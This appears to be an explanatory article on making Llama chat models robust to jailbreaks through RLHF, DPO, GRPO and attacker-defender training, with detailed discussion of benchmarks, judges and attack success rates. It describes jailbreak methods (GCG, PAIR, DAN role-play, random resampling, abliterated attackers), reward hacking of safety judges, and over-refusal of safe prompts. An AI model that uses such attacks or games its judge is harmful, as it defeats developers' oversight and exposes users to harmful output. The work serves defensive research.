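# Adversarial training and reinforcement learning for Llama chat models: the measured gains in robustness to jailbreaks

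## How are Llama chat models taught to refuse, and what do adversarial training and reinforcement learning add?

Llama is a family of large language models from Meta. Meta publishes the models' weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model writes, so anyone who accepts the licence can download, run and retrain the models. The chat versions hold conversations and follow instructions, and Meta has trained them to refuse harmful requests, such as writing a scam email. The refusals are not reliable. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a safety-trained model answer a harmful request it would normally refuse.

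*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) divides jailbreaks into token-level and prompt-level attacks. In a token-level attack, the attacker searches for a string of characters, often gibberish to a human reader, that gets the model to answer a harmful request. The search usually requires access to the model's weights. In a prompt-level attack, the attacker rewords the request in ordinary language and needs only a chat window. Researchers usually report the results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that draw a harmful answer.

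Adversarial training is the most direct response to jailbreaks. It trains the model on attacks against it so that it learns to withstand them. One way to do this is reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to write the high-scoring ones. Meta was already using reinforcement learning on Llama 2 in 2023, for a related but more limited purpose.

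### Llama 2: demonstrations, then feedback

A base model only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), so it continues a harmful question in whatever way its training data makes likely. Meta did not remove toxic documents from the pretraining data for Llama 2. The company argued in its technical report, *Llama 2* (2023), that a model pretrained on such data needs fewer examples for safety tuning, and warned developers not to deploy the base model without that tuning.

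The tuning began with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on prompts paired with good answers. Meta collected 27,540 of these pairs. For the safety portion, annotators invented prompts they thought would provoke an unsafe answer and wrote a safe answer to each. Meta stopped collecting safety demonstrations after a few thousand because the model's own safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's.

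A model can learn to refuse from few examples in this way, but it can easily learn to refuse too much. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion weights, on 256 safety examples whose answers consisted only of a refusal statement. The model then complied with 3% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench, a common test set, but also with just 48% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which only look dangerous. With 2,048 such examples, compliance on the safe prompts fell to 16%. When the examples gave a reason instead of the refusal statement, compliance on the safe prompts stayed between 71% and 75% at the three smaller data sizes, and the model gave hardly any more harmful answers.

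Feedback came next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and a model learns to predict their choices. Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, saw two answers from different model variants and picked the better one; the company gathered more than 1.4 million comparisons. It then trained a reward model, a network that reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single score $r(x,y)$. Training minimises

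$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. (Meta added a margin that demanded a wider gap where annotators had expressed a strong preference.)

Llama 2 had two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because a single network struggled to learn both. Only 18% of the safety comparisons paired a safe answer with an unsafe one, and in 35% both answers were unsafe, so the annotator could only pick the less bad one. During reinforcement learning, Meta used the safety score if it was below 0.15 or if the prompt had been tagged as risky, and the helpfulness score otherwise. The 0.15 threshold caught only 55% of unsafe answers on Meta's own test set, so the method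 relied heavily on the tags.

The chat model then trained to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, called the policy, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training prompts, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the same model before this stage. The first term is the expected reward. The second penalizes the policy for drifting from the reference. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which averages the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. An answer that is four times as likely under the policy as under the reference contributes $\beta \ln 4$, or about 0.014 at the $\beta$ of 0.01 that Meta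 used for its 7B and 13B models. Without the penalty, the policy tends to find text that the reward model scores highly but people do not, which is called reward hacking.

Meta worked towards this objective in two ways. In rejection sampling, the 70B model generated many answers to each prompt, and Meta fine-tuned it on the answers that the reward model scored highest. Meta fine-tuned the smaller Llama 2 models on the same answers. In the last version, Meta added proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO samples an answer and compares its reward with the reward predicted by a second network, the value model. It makes the answer more likely if the reward is higher than predicted and less likely if it is lower. PPO also clips the change to keep each update small.

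Meta tested the effect of safety training by holding its helpfulness data fixed at about 0.9 million examples and raising the safety data in steps from none to about 0.1 million. Safety scores rose and average helpfulness stayed level. False refusals also rose. They remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but were much more common on 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for the recipe of a sweet called Christmas Crack. Meta's own reward models supplied the safety and helpfulness scores, so the experiment shows that training moved the model in the intended direction but gives less evidence of how it would fare against a determined attacker. Meta suggested only that RLHF "may" make a model more robust to jailbreaks.

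### Llama 3 and direct preference optimisation

Meta post-trained the Llama 3.1 models with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead of PPO. Its technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which calls the models Llama 3, describes six rounds, each applying fine-tuning and then DPO. Meta had also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computing on large models and gave better results, especially at following instructions.

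DPO has the same aim as RLHF and reaches it without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. For a given reward, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

the reference model reweighted towards high-reward answers. $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, and nobody can compute it in practice, because it sums over every possible answer. But the equation also runs backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

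$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The reward-model loss above uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the policy in training, and let $d(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ measure how far training has shifted the log-probability of an answer. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the other, the loss is

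$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_w)-d(y_l)\,]\big).$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so both shifts are zero and the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of a safe answer and halves that of a harmful one, the loss falls to about 0.626 with $\beta = 0.1$, Meta's setting for Llama 3. IPO, a relative of DPO, replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one and drops the assumption that preferences follow from a hidden score.

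For safety, Meta added adversarial and borderline prompts to the preference data. Some of the adversarial prompts were written with jailbreak techniques, while the borderline prompts resembled adversarial ones but should get a helpful answer. Meta tracked the violation rate and the false refusal rate together because a model that always refuses is "maximally safe, but not helpful in the slightest". The 8B model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70B model to reach comparable safety, and was worse at telling adversarial prompts from borderline ones.

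Meta also released Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier that screens prompts and answers. Screening both cut the 405B model's violations in English by 86% and roughly doubled its false refusals. Such a filter protects a product without changing the chat model, whereas the training methods described next try to change the model itself. Meta's red team, made up of staff and outside experts who attack a model to find its faults, still got harmful answers with role play, fictional framing and conversations that escalated over several turns. Meta acknowledges in its report that skilled attackers may find new jailbreaks.

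### GRPO: scoring an answer against its siblings

DPO in its original form learns from pairs collected beforehand. Reinforcement learning lets the model produce fresh answers as it changes, which matters if the prompts are changing too. The obstacle with PPO is the value model, usually a network about as large as the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to train a model on mathematics, does without it. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. The advantage of answer $i$, meaning how strongly training pushes its probability up or down, is

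$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token in the answer receives the same advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clip, and puts the penalty for drifting directly into the loss.

Take a jailbreak prompt to which a Llama model writes four answers. A judge (a classifier or language model that labels answers) gives 1 to a safe answer and 0 to a harmful one. The advantages then depend on how many of the four were safe:

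| Scores of the four answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of each safe answer | Advantage of each harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | none written |

In the top row, the single harmful answer gets a push three times as strong as each safe one, because its score is three times as far from the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps that ratio but enlarges every advantage in the row. The increase is larger when nearly all the answers agree, so those prompts carry extra weight in training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias and notes a proposal to remove the division, which would weaken the signal from prompts on which the model almost always fails. In safety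 training the bias could be useful, since a model that gives a harmful answer once in four tries is still unsafe.

The bottom row matters more for adversarial training. When all four answers are safe, or all four are harmful, every reward equals the mean, so the prompt does nothing to make the model's answers safer. A fixed list of jailbreaks therefore becomes less useful as the model improves, and training needs a supply of attacks that still work some of the time.

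### From the average prompt to the worst one

The RLHF objective is an average over the prompts in $\mathcal{D}$. If one prompt in a hundred thousand has a certain odd phrasing that produces harmful answers, the failure barely changes the average, but an attacker who discovers the phrasing will use it every time. Meta called safety a "long-tail problem" and dealt with it by having people write more challenging prompts.

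Adversarial training changes the objective itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it down for image classifiers as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\, L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

The inner step searches the permitted changes $\delta$ to the input $x$ for the one that makes the model's loss $L$ as high as possible. The outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on that changed input. The search then repeats against the updated model. For images, the permitted set $\mathcal{S}$ contains changes too small for a person to notice, and the inner step is easy to approximate by repeatedly moving $\delta$ up the gradient of the loss and bringing it back inside $\mathcal{S}$ whenever it grows too large.

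Two findings from the image work are relevant to language models. First, if the loss is small for every change in $\mathcal{S}$, no attack within $\mathcal{S}$ succeeds, but attacks outside $\mathcal{S}$ still might. Establishing that the loss is small requires an inner search that comes close to the true worst case. Second, networks had to be considerably larger to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images. Even so, the best model on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, classified only 46% of images correctly under the strongest attacks tested.

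Applying the scheme to Llama raises a problem at each step. In the outer step, a model trained only on harmful prompts can minimize its loss by refusing everything, so adversarial training for language models adds a utility loss computed on ordinary data, as *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training* explains. In the inner step, text consists of whole tokens, so a prompt can't be changed by small amounts, and searching for a strong new jailbreak at every training step takes a lot of compute. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) instead perturbs the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, where gradients work as they do on images. These attacks take little compute, but they don't correspond to anything a user could type, so experiments are needed to show whether robustness to them extends to written jailbreaks.

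### Where reinforcement learning comes in

The other option is to keep the attacks as text and train a second language model to write them. This attacker rewords a harmful request, the defender (the model meant to become safe) answers it, and a judge labels the answer. Reinforcement learning can then be used for either step of the min-max problem, training the attacker or training the defender.

Reinforcement learning can carry out the outer step by training the defender. The defender writes several answers to each attack, and GRPO or a similar algorithm makes the safe ones more likely. The attacks may come from a fixed collection, which limits the inner maximum to the strongest attacks it contains. Reinforcement learning can also approximate the inner step by training the attacker, which earns reward when its rewording draws a harmful answer and so learns what currently works. When both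 are trained, each adapts to the other. The usual procedure alternates between improving the attacker and training the defender on its prompts. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) consider alternation inefficient and possibly unstable, and update both models at the same time. A single model can also take both roles, although they object that a model able to write harmful attacks on request will be unsafe as a defender.

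A learned attacker needs some counterpart to the set $\mathcal{S}$, or it could earn its reward by making a different request. Paulus and colleagues use a judge that rejects any rewording that changes the meaning of the original request, and a drift penalty that keeps the attacks close to readable text. The resulting robustness is to natural-language attacks, and it has to be tested empirically because a language model that samples promising prompts is not guaranteed to find the worst one.

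These methods overlap with preference training. Paulus and colleagues use a version of DPO whose pairs come from the current models during training, because they expect a language model to be better at picking the safer of two answers than at scoring a single answer. Meta's training of Llama 3 was similar in some ways. Red-teamers and automatically generated adversarial prompts contributed to the next round of safety data, but this process was far slower than using an attacker that updates at every step.

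### Which Llama models the evidence concerns

Most academic work on these methods uses the 8B Llama models, probably because of cost. Stored at two bytes per weight, an 8B model takes up about 16 gigabytes, a 70B model 140, and the 405B model 810, which is more than a machine with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips can hold. Training needs several times the memory of the weights alone, and reinforcement learning also requires a frozen reference copy of the defender, a judge, often an attacker, and a value model if the algorithm is PPO. Paulus and colleagues paired their 8B defender with an 8B attacker and a 70B judge. Meta found it harder to balance violations against false refusals in the 8B model than in its larger models, and image classifiers needed extra capacity to become robust, so gains and side effects measured at 8B may not be the same at 70B.

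Meta's new models are also no longer Llama models. In April 2026 the company launched a different family with Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*, at first without the emphasis on open weights. When version 1.3 came out in September, Meta would not say whether it would release the weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Meta released the weights of a Muse model on 15 October, with *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). That announcement lists only Muse models and does not mention Llama's future. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, ranked Muse Spark Open as the strongest American open model by some distance, but behind the best Chinese ones. It has 816 billion weights, about a hundred times as many as the Llama models in most robustness studies. Meta gave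 it extra safety training because the weights are open, but the announcement does not describe the method. Llama 3.1 8B is still used in research, as the 2026 experiments above show, and results on it are best read as evidence about training methods on a small, older model.

These results also cover only attacks made through prompts. Anyone who has the weights can retrain or edit a model until it stops refusing, and training it to withstand jailbreaks does not by itself prevent that. For example, because the standard Llama-3.1-8B refused to write attacks, Paulus and colleagues used an "abliterated" copy, one with its refusals removed, as the attacker.

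## How is robustness measured, and how comparable are the numbers?

Researchers measure robustness by sending the model a set of prompts and having a judge label each answer. The labels give the ASR on harmful prompts and benign compliance, the share of prompts that the model answers, on harmless ones. The two figures should be considered together, for the same reason that Meta tracked violations alongside false refusals. Some benchmarks replace the ASR with the share of harmful prompts that a model handles safely, which is 100% minus the ASR.

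A judge can check whether the model refused, or whether the answer would help someone do harm. The two checks give different results when an answer engages with the request but contains nothing dangerous. AdvGame trains a model to write such answers and steer the user towards safe, related information, so Paulus and colleagues, who developed it, asked their judge to check for harm rather than refusal.

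A single ASR can also combine two problems that *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) separates. A safety evaluation uses plain harmful requests. A jailbreak evaluation applies an attack to the same requests and measures how much worse the model behaves. Most results on Llama give only the ASR on attack prompts, which also counts requests the model would have answered without any attack.

### What the benchmarks contain

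Three papers from 2026 supply much of the reinforcement-learning evidence on Llama, and all of them draw on a test suite from Ai2, an American research institute. One is the AdvGame paper. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, trained a separate model for each role. Their main prompt sets are these:

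| Benchmark | Prompts |
|---|---|
| HarmBench, plain | About 320 direct harmful requests |
| HarmBench, adversarial | 1,500 attacks computed in advance, 100 from each of 15 methods |
| WildJailbreak | 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, written by a model with tactics found in real chatbot conversations |
| WildGuardTest | 412 plain and 337 adversarial harmful prompts (sizes inferred from the published percentages) |
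| DAN ("Do Anything Now") | 300 prompts based on jailbreaks that users shared, which tell the model to play a character without rules |
| StrongREJECT | Plain requests for specific harmful information |
| OR-Bench-Toxic | 655 plainly toxic prompts in ten categories (Liu and colleagues give 600) |
| XSTest | 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, and 200 unsafe counterparts |

XSTest and WildJailbreak both measure benign compliance, but they test for different mistakes, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other. An XSTest prompt uses an alarming word in a harmless question, such as how to kill a Linux process. A harmless WildJailbreak prompt puts an innocent request inside the elaborate structure of a jailbreak.

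WildJailbreak is also the benchmark closest to the training data. All three methods train on its plain prompts, and Paulus and colleagues used 512 of its adversarial prompts, half of them harmless, to monitor training. A gain on WildJailbreak is therefore weaker evidence of robustness to unfamiliar attacks than the same gain on another benchmark.

The judges vary as much as the prompts. WildGuard, a classifier with seven billion weights, labels whether a prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The newer classifier Qwen3Guard has a middle category, "controversial", which Wen and colleagues count as harmful. Paulus and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, written instructions for judging answers. HarmBench comes with its own classifier, built on Llama 2 13B, and StrongREJECT comes with a grader meant to match human opinions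 of how effective a jailbreak was.

### Fixed prompts and adaptive attacks

All the prompt sets in the table are static, meaning they predate the model under test. This matters most for HarmBench's adversarial set. Ten of its 15 methods tailor a prompt to a particular model, and HarmBench ran them against about twenty older open models, including three sizes of Llama 2 but no Llama 3.1 model. The set therefore measures how well attacks on other models transfer to Llama 3.1. A real attacker can instead download Llama 3.1 and search for prompts that work on it.

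Paulus and colleagues compared the fixed HarmBench attacks with three known adaptive attacks on the untouched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of the model. The fixed attacks succeeded 25.0% of the time. PAIR and TAP, in which another language model keeps rewording the request after seeing the answers, reached 42.5% and 49.0%. GCG, a token-level search, reached 42.8%. Some of the gap arises because adaptive attacks also get several tries at each request and the fixed set includes some weak methods. Still, someone who read only the fixed score would have underestimated the risk by almost half.

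Readers can't judge from an adaptive attack's name how hard the researchers tried to break the model. Wen and colleagues ran GCG for only 50 steps and got a 20.6% attack success rate on the same Llama model. In that experiment, plain requests with no attack succeeded 26.7% of the time. An attacker could always send the plain request instead, so the 20.6% reflects a weak search and is little evidence of the model's robustness.

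Robustness scores can also depend on the model's operating state. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) held the attack fixed and varied that state. Robustness in the default state did not reliably carry over to the others, and nearly all published scores come from the default state.

### One untouched model, three sets of scores

Each of the three papers reports scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as Meta released it. No new training is involved, so the scores ought to match. They are percentages, and all but the last row are ASRs:

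| Test | AdvGame | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, plain | 15.3 | 16.3 | 9.4 |
| HarmBench, adversarial | 25.0 | 25.9 | 21.3 |
| WildJailbreak, adversarial | 58.6 | 67.5 | 65.9 |
| WildGuardTest, adversarial | 29.7 | 23.7 | 18.7 |
| DAN | 49.3 | 54.0 | 51.7 |
| XSTest, safe prompts answered | 84.4 | 92.4 | 90.8 |

The difference in judges probably explains part of the spread. GPT-4o scored the AdvGame column, and WildGuard scored the Self-RedTeam column. The AdvGame column has the lowest score on WildJailbreak and the highest on WildGuardTest, so GPT-4o is not simply the stricter judge, and no single correction would convert one paper's scores into another's.

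The other two columns are harder to explain. Wen and colleagues write in an appendix that they followed the procedure of Liu and colleagues and used WildGuard for the Llama models. Both teams set the temperature to zero, which makes the model pick the most likely token at every step. Both allowed up to 8,192 tokens and passed only the first 512 tokens of the final answer to the judge, so it would miss any harmful detail after that point. Yet WildGuard flagged 80 harmful answers to the 337 adversarial WildGuardTest prompts in one paper and 63 in the other.

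Neither paper explains the difference. Wen and colleagues warn that the model's performance varies with the version of vLLM, the software that runs it. A different system prompt could also contribute, as could a different judge, since their main text names Qwen3Guard as the default judge and only the appendix mentions WildGuard. On HarmBench, the two teams may also have drawn different samples of 1,500 attacks.

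This becomes a problem when a paper copies another paper's scores. Liu and colleagues did not release their Llama model, so Wen and colleagues compared the published Self-RedTeam results with a baseline they had measured themselves. Self-RedTeam's 9.4% on WildGuardTest is a 60% reduction from its own baseline of 23.7%, but only a 50% reduction from the 18.7% in the MAGIC paper. A gap of five points between papers could come entirely from the test set-up, so it is much safer to compare results within one paper, where every model is run through the same software and judge.

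### Percentages, points and chance

Similar absolute reductions in ASR can give very different relative reductions. Wen and colleagues tested the same 320 plain HarmBench requests under two judges. With the classifier, the ASR fell from 9.4% for the original Llama to 0% for their trained model, a relative reduction of 100%. With GPT-4o, it fell from 26.7% to 16.9%, a relative reduction of 37%. The absolute reduction was about ten percentage points both times. The relative reduction was smaller with GPT-4o because it labelled many more answers harmful both before and after training.

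A low baseline can also make a small absolute drop look large when it is reported as a percentage reduction. Liu and colleagues report improvements of "up to 95%". On Llama, the matching figure is a drop from 6.3% to 0.3% on the plain WildGuardTest prompts, or about 25 fewer harmful answers out of 412. Their 68% reduction on WildJailbreak was a larger absolute drop, at 46 percentage points compared with 6.

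Averages of relative changes need care because the size of each change depends on whether successes or failures are counted. Liu and colleagues report an average improvement of 45.2% for Llama, which combines falls in ASR with rises in the share of prompts handled safely. On OR-Bench, the safe share rose from 86.4% to 94.2%, which the average counts as a 9.1% gain. If failures are counted instead, the same result is a 57% reduction, from 13.6% to 5.8%.

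Chance sets another limit. If a model answers a proportion $p$ of $n$ independently drawn prompts, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a model that answers 92% of the 250 safe XSTest prompts, the 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.92\times0.08/250}$, or about 3.4 points, so the score is compatible with a true rate from about 89% to 95%. The margin is about 5.7 points for an ASR of 50% on DAN's 300 prompts, and 2.2 points for 25% on HarmBench's 1,500. The HarmBench margin is too small, because many of the 1,500 attacks disguise the same underlying requests and so are not independent. A score of zero harmful answers on 320 prompts is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%.

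The best way to compare two models on the same prompts is to count the prompts on which they differ. Suppose compliance on XSTest rises from 230 to 235 prompts. This is modest evidence of improvement if the new model complies with five prompts that the old one refused and refuses none that the old one answered, but hardly any evidence if it gained 20 and lost 15. Published tables seldom include these counts. This comparison also doesn't account for differences between training runs, which can produce different models from the same recipe.

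### When one judge both trains and marks

A model can also reward-hack a safety judge. If a classifier tends to pass harmful advice that includes warnings, the model may learn to add warnings. A test scored by the same classifier would then show a safety gain even though the advice was still harmful.

Self-RedTeam's Llama results are exposed to this risk because WildGuard

supplied the training reward and also scored the tests. MAGIC used Qwen3Guard for both purposes on its Qwen models, but on Llama, according to its appendix, it used Qwen3Guard for the reward and WildGuard to score the tests. Paulus and colleagues trained their Llama model with a 70B Llama judge and tested it with GPT-4o.

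The paper also reports signs that a model can exploit its judge, though these experiments used Qwen2.5-7B rather than a Llama model. When the judge scored each answer separately instead of choosing the better of two, rewards looked better during training, but the attack success rate measured with GPT-4o was higher. It was 14.1% on HarmBench, against 4.7% with the normal judge, and 30.8% against 8.5% on WildJailbreak. Replacing the 32B judge with a 7B one also raised the rewards, which the paper interprets as another warning of reward hacking. The rewards are weak evidence by themselves because they came from different judges. The worse GPT-4o results are stronger evidence.

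Liu and colleagues offer three checks, the most direct of which replaced the training judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3Guard as the source of reward and evaluated it with WildGuard. If the original gains had come from gaming WildGuard, this model should have scored worse than the one trained with WildGuard. It scored slightly better, with an ASR of 14.2% on adversarial HarmBench prompts, against 16.1% for the version trained with WildGuard and 27.8% for the original model. This is good evidence that most of the gain was real, unless the two classifiers share blind spots. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on Llama.

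Another check used adaptive attacks scored by HarmBench's classifier or GPT-4o, and the ASR of the trained Qwen models fell there too. The remaining check is less convincing. Liu and colleagues argue that XSTest, StrongREJECT, DAN and OR-Bench rely on predefined labels and not on a guard model. But those labels only show whether the prompt is harmful, and by their own description, a classifier still judges whether the answer is safe or a refusal.

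The other two teams supplied a further test without setting out to. Both downloaded the released Self-RedTeam version of Qwen2.5-7B and marked it with their own judges. The table gives the ASR, in percent, before and after Self-RedTeam training:

| Test | WildGuard (also the training judge) | Qwen3Guard | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, adversarial | 27.8 → 16.1 | 36.3 → 23.7 | 31.6 → 16.8 |
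| WildJailbreak, adversarial | 86.4 → 48.9 | 70.1 → 44.2 | 69.6 → 41.1 |
| WildGuardTest, adversarial | 30.3 → 17.9 | 36.5 → 25.5 | 38.6 → 22.0 |
| DAN | 39.0 → 22.2 | 32.7 → 32.3 | 36.3 → 36.3 |

The outside judges' scores confirm a large gain on three of the four tests but show practically none on DAN. Overfitting to WildGuard would produce that pattern, but so could a difference in how the teams prompted the model, because Self-RedTeam trains it to reason in a special format before answering.

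Wen and colleagues also compared judges. On plain HarmBench requests to the untouched Qwen2.5-7B, the ASR was 25.6% as judged by GPT-4o and 24.1% as judged by Qwen3Guard, though the two may have flagged different answers. This model had never trained against Qwen3Guard, so the comparison could not show whether such training leads a model to exploit the judge. Wen and colleagues note that the judges can diverge on strongly trained defenders. For their Llama model, the ASR was 0% under one judge and 16.9% under the other.

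### From one try to many

An ASR usually describes one try per prompt, but attackers can try again. With Llama they can do so on their own hardware, where no provider limits the number of attempts. If each try has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{10}\approx 0.40.$$

Real tries are not independent. At temperature zero, sending the same prompt twice gives essentially the same answer. Requests also differ in difficulty. An average ASR of 5% could mean that every request has a 5% chance of working on each try, or that one request in ten works half the time and the rest never work. In the second case, ten tries raise the ASR to only about 10%, because the other 90% of requests never succeed. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts.

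Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model these differences between requests. They assume that the success chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For a large number of tries $N$, the expected ASR is then approximately

$$\mathrm{ASR}@N\approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

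where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The share of requests that have not yet yielded a harmful answer shrinks as a power of $N$, and $\alpha$ sets the speed. To predict a large number of tries from a small number $n$, they fit $\alpha$ to the observed successes and use

$$\mathrm{ASR}@N\approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR}@n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

For example, if 80% of requests have succeeded after 100 tries and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the share that hasn't succeeded falls from 20% to about 8% after 1,000 tries, for an ASR of 92%. If every request had the same chance of succeeding on each try, almost all of them would have succeeded by then.

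Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 HarmBench requests, with three attacks, two target models and two judges. Predictions for 1,000 tries, based on 100 tries, differed from the measured value by 1.66 points on average. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true chance, was off by 12.04 points because it predicts that a request with no successes in 100 tries will never succeed.

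After 1,000 tries per request, the measured attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was between 88% and 100% for every combination of attack and judge. One of the attacks only changed letters and capitals at random, and it needed 484 tries per request to reach 95% under HarmBench's classifier. The ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, the random changes did worse than a trained attack on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth.

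Judge errors also accumulate over many tries. If a judge mislabels one in 1,000 safe answers as harmful, and the errors are independent, 1,000 safe answers have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. After 1,000 random changes to each prompt, the ASR on Llama was 97.6% according to HarmBench's classifier and 88.0% according to the second judge. A careful estimate of risk over many tries would include a recheck of the answers counted as successes.

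How attack success grows with the number of samples also depends on the attack. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* that success grows slowly, as a power of the number of samples, when the attacker only resamples, but can grow exponentially when the attacker injects an adversarial prompt. A curve fitted to a weak attack may therefore be of little use for predicting the success of a stronger one.

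*Helpful to a Fault* (2026), which tests AI agents over several turns and languages, also records when the first success occurs. Its discovery curve, borrowed from the survival analysis used in medicine to study waiting times, shows the share of harmful goals for which some strategy has worked by the $s$-th attempt. The area under the curve summarises it in one number. Two models might both comply with 60% of goals within ten strategies. If one usually complies on the first strategy and the other on the tenth, their final ASRs are the same, but the first model has a much larger area.

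### Counting the attacker's effort

Counting tries ignores how much computation each one takes. Filling in a ready-made template takes almost no computation, while a search with the model's gradients may need thousands of calculations for a single prompt. Security engineers have long rated a system by its work factor, the computation needed to break it when the attacker knows the design. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, apply this idea to language models. They add up the floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) that an attack uses and plot the risk of success against that total. They also give two summary figures for the average computation that a successful attack needs.

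Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten models from three families at four stages of training, attacking them with gradient searches, repeated rewording and templates. Larger models were harder to break with gradient searches. Further alignment training did not always increase the effort an attack required, and at some stages it reduced it. A fixed limit on the number of queries can hide this drop.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures effort as the expected cost in dollars of finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on at least a set share of the requests in some area of harm. It assumes that the attacker screens each candidate on a few requests before paying for a full test. Where no candidate worked, the leaderboard gives a lower bound instead of a score. It estimates with 95% confidence that finding a universal jailbreak, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200. That bound depends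 on the pool of candidates tried, and an attacker with a better idea could pay less.

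## What has adversarial training on the model's internal activations achieved?

Adversarial training needs new attacks as the model changes, so the computing needed to find them largely determines whether the method is practical. The first successful version for chat models searched for attacks in text. Later versions attacked the model's internal activations, which took far less computing, and on Llama they cut the success rate of many attacks to a few percent. It is less certain how much usefulness the models lost, because retests in 2026 found much larger losses than some of the original papers reported.

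### R2D2: searching for text

*HarmBench* (2024) introduced both the benchmark of that name and a training method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2). R2D2 used attacks from GCG, the token-level search, which took about 20 minutes to produce one attack on a 7B model with an A100 GPU. GCG is slow because the gradient only roughly indicates which tokens to swap, so at every step it runs the model on hundreds of candidate prompts and keeps the best.

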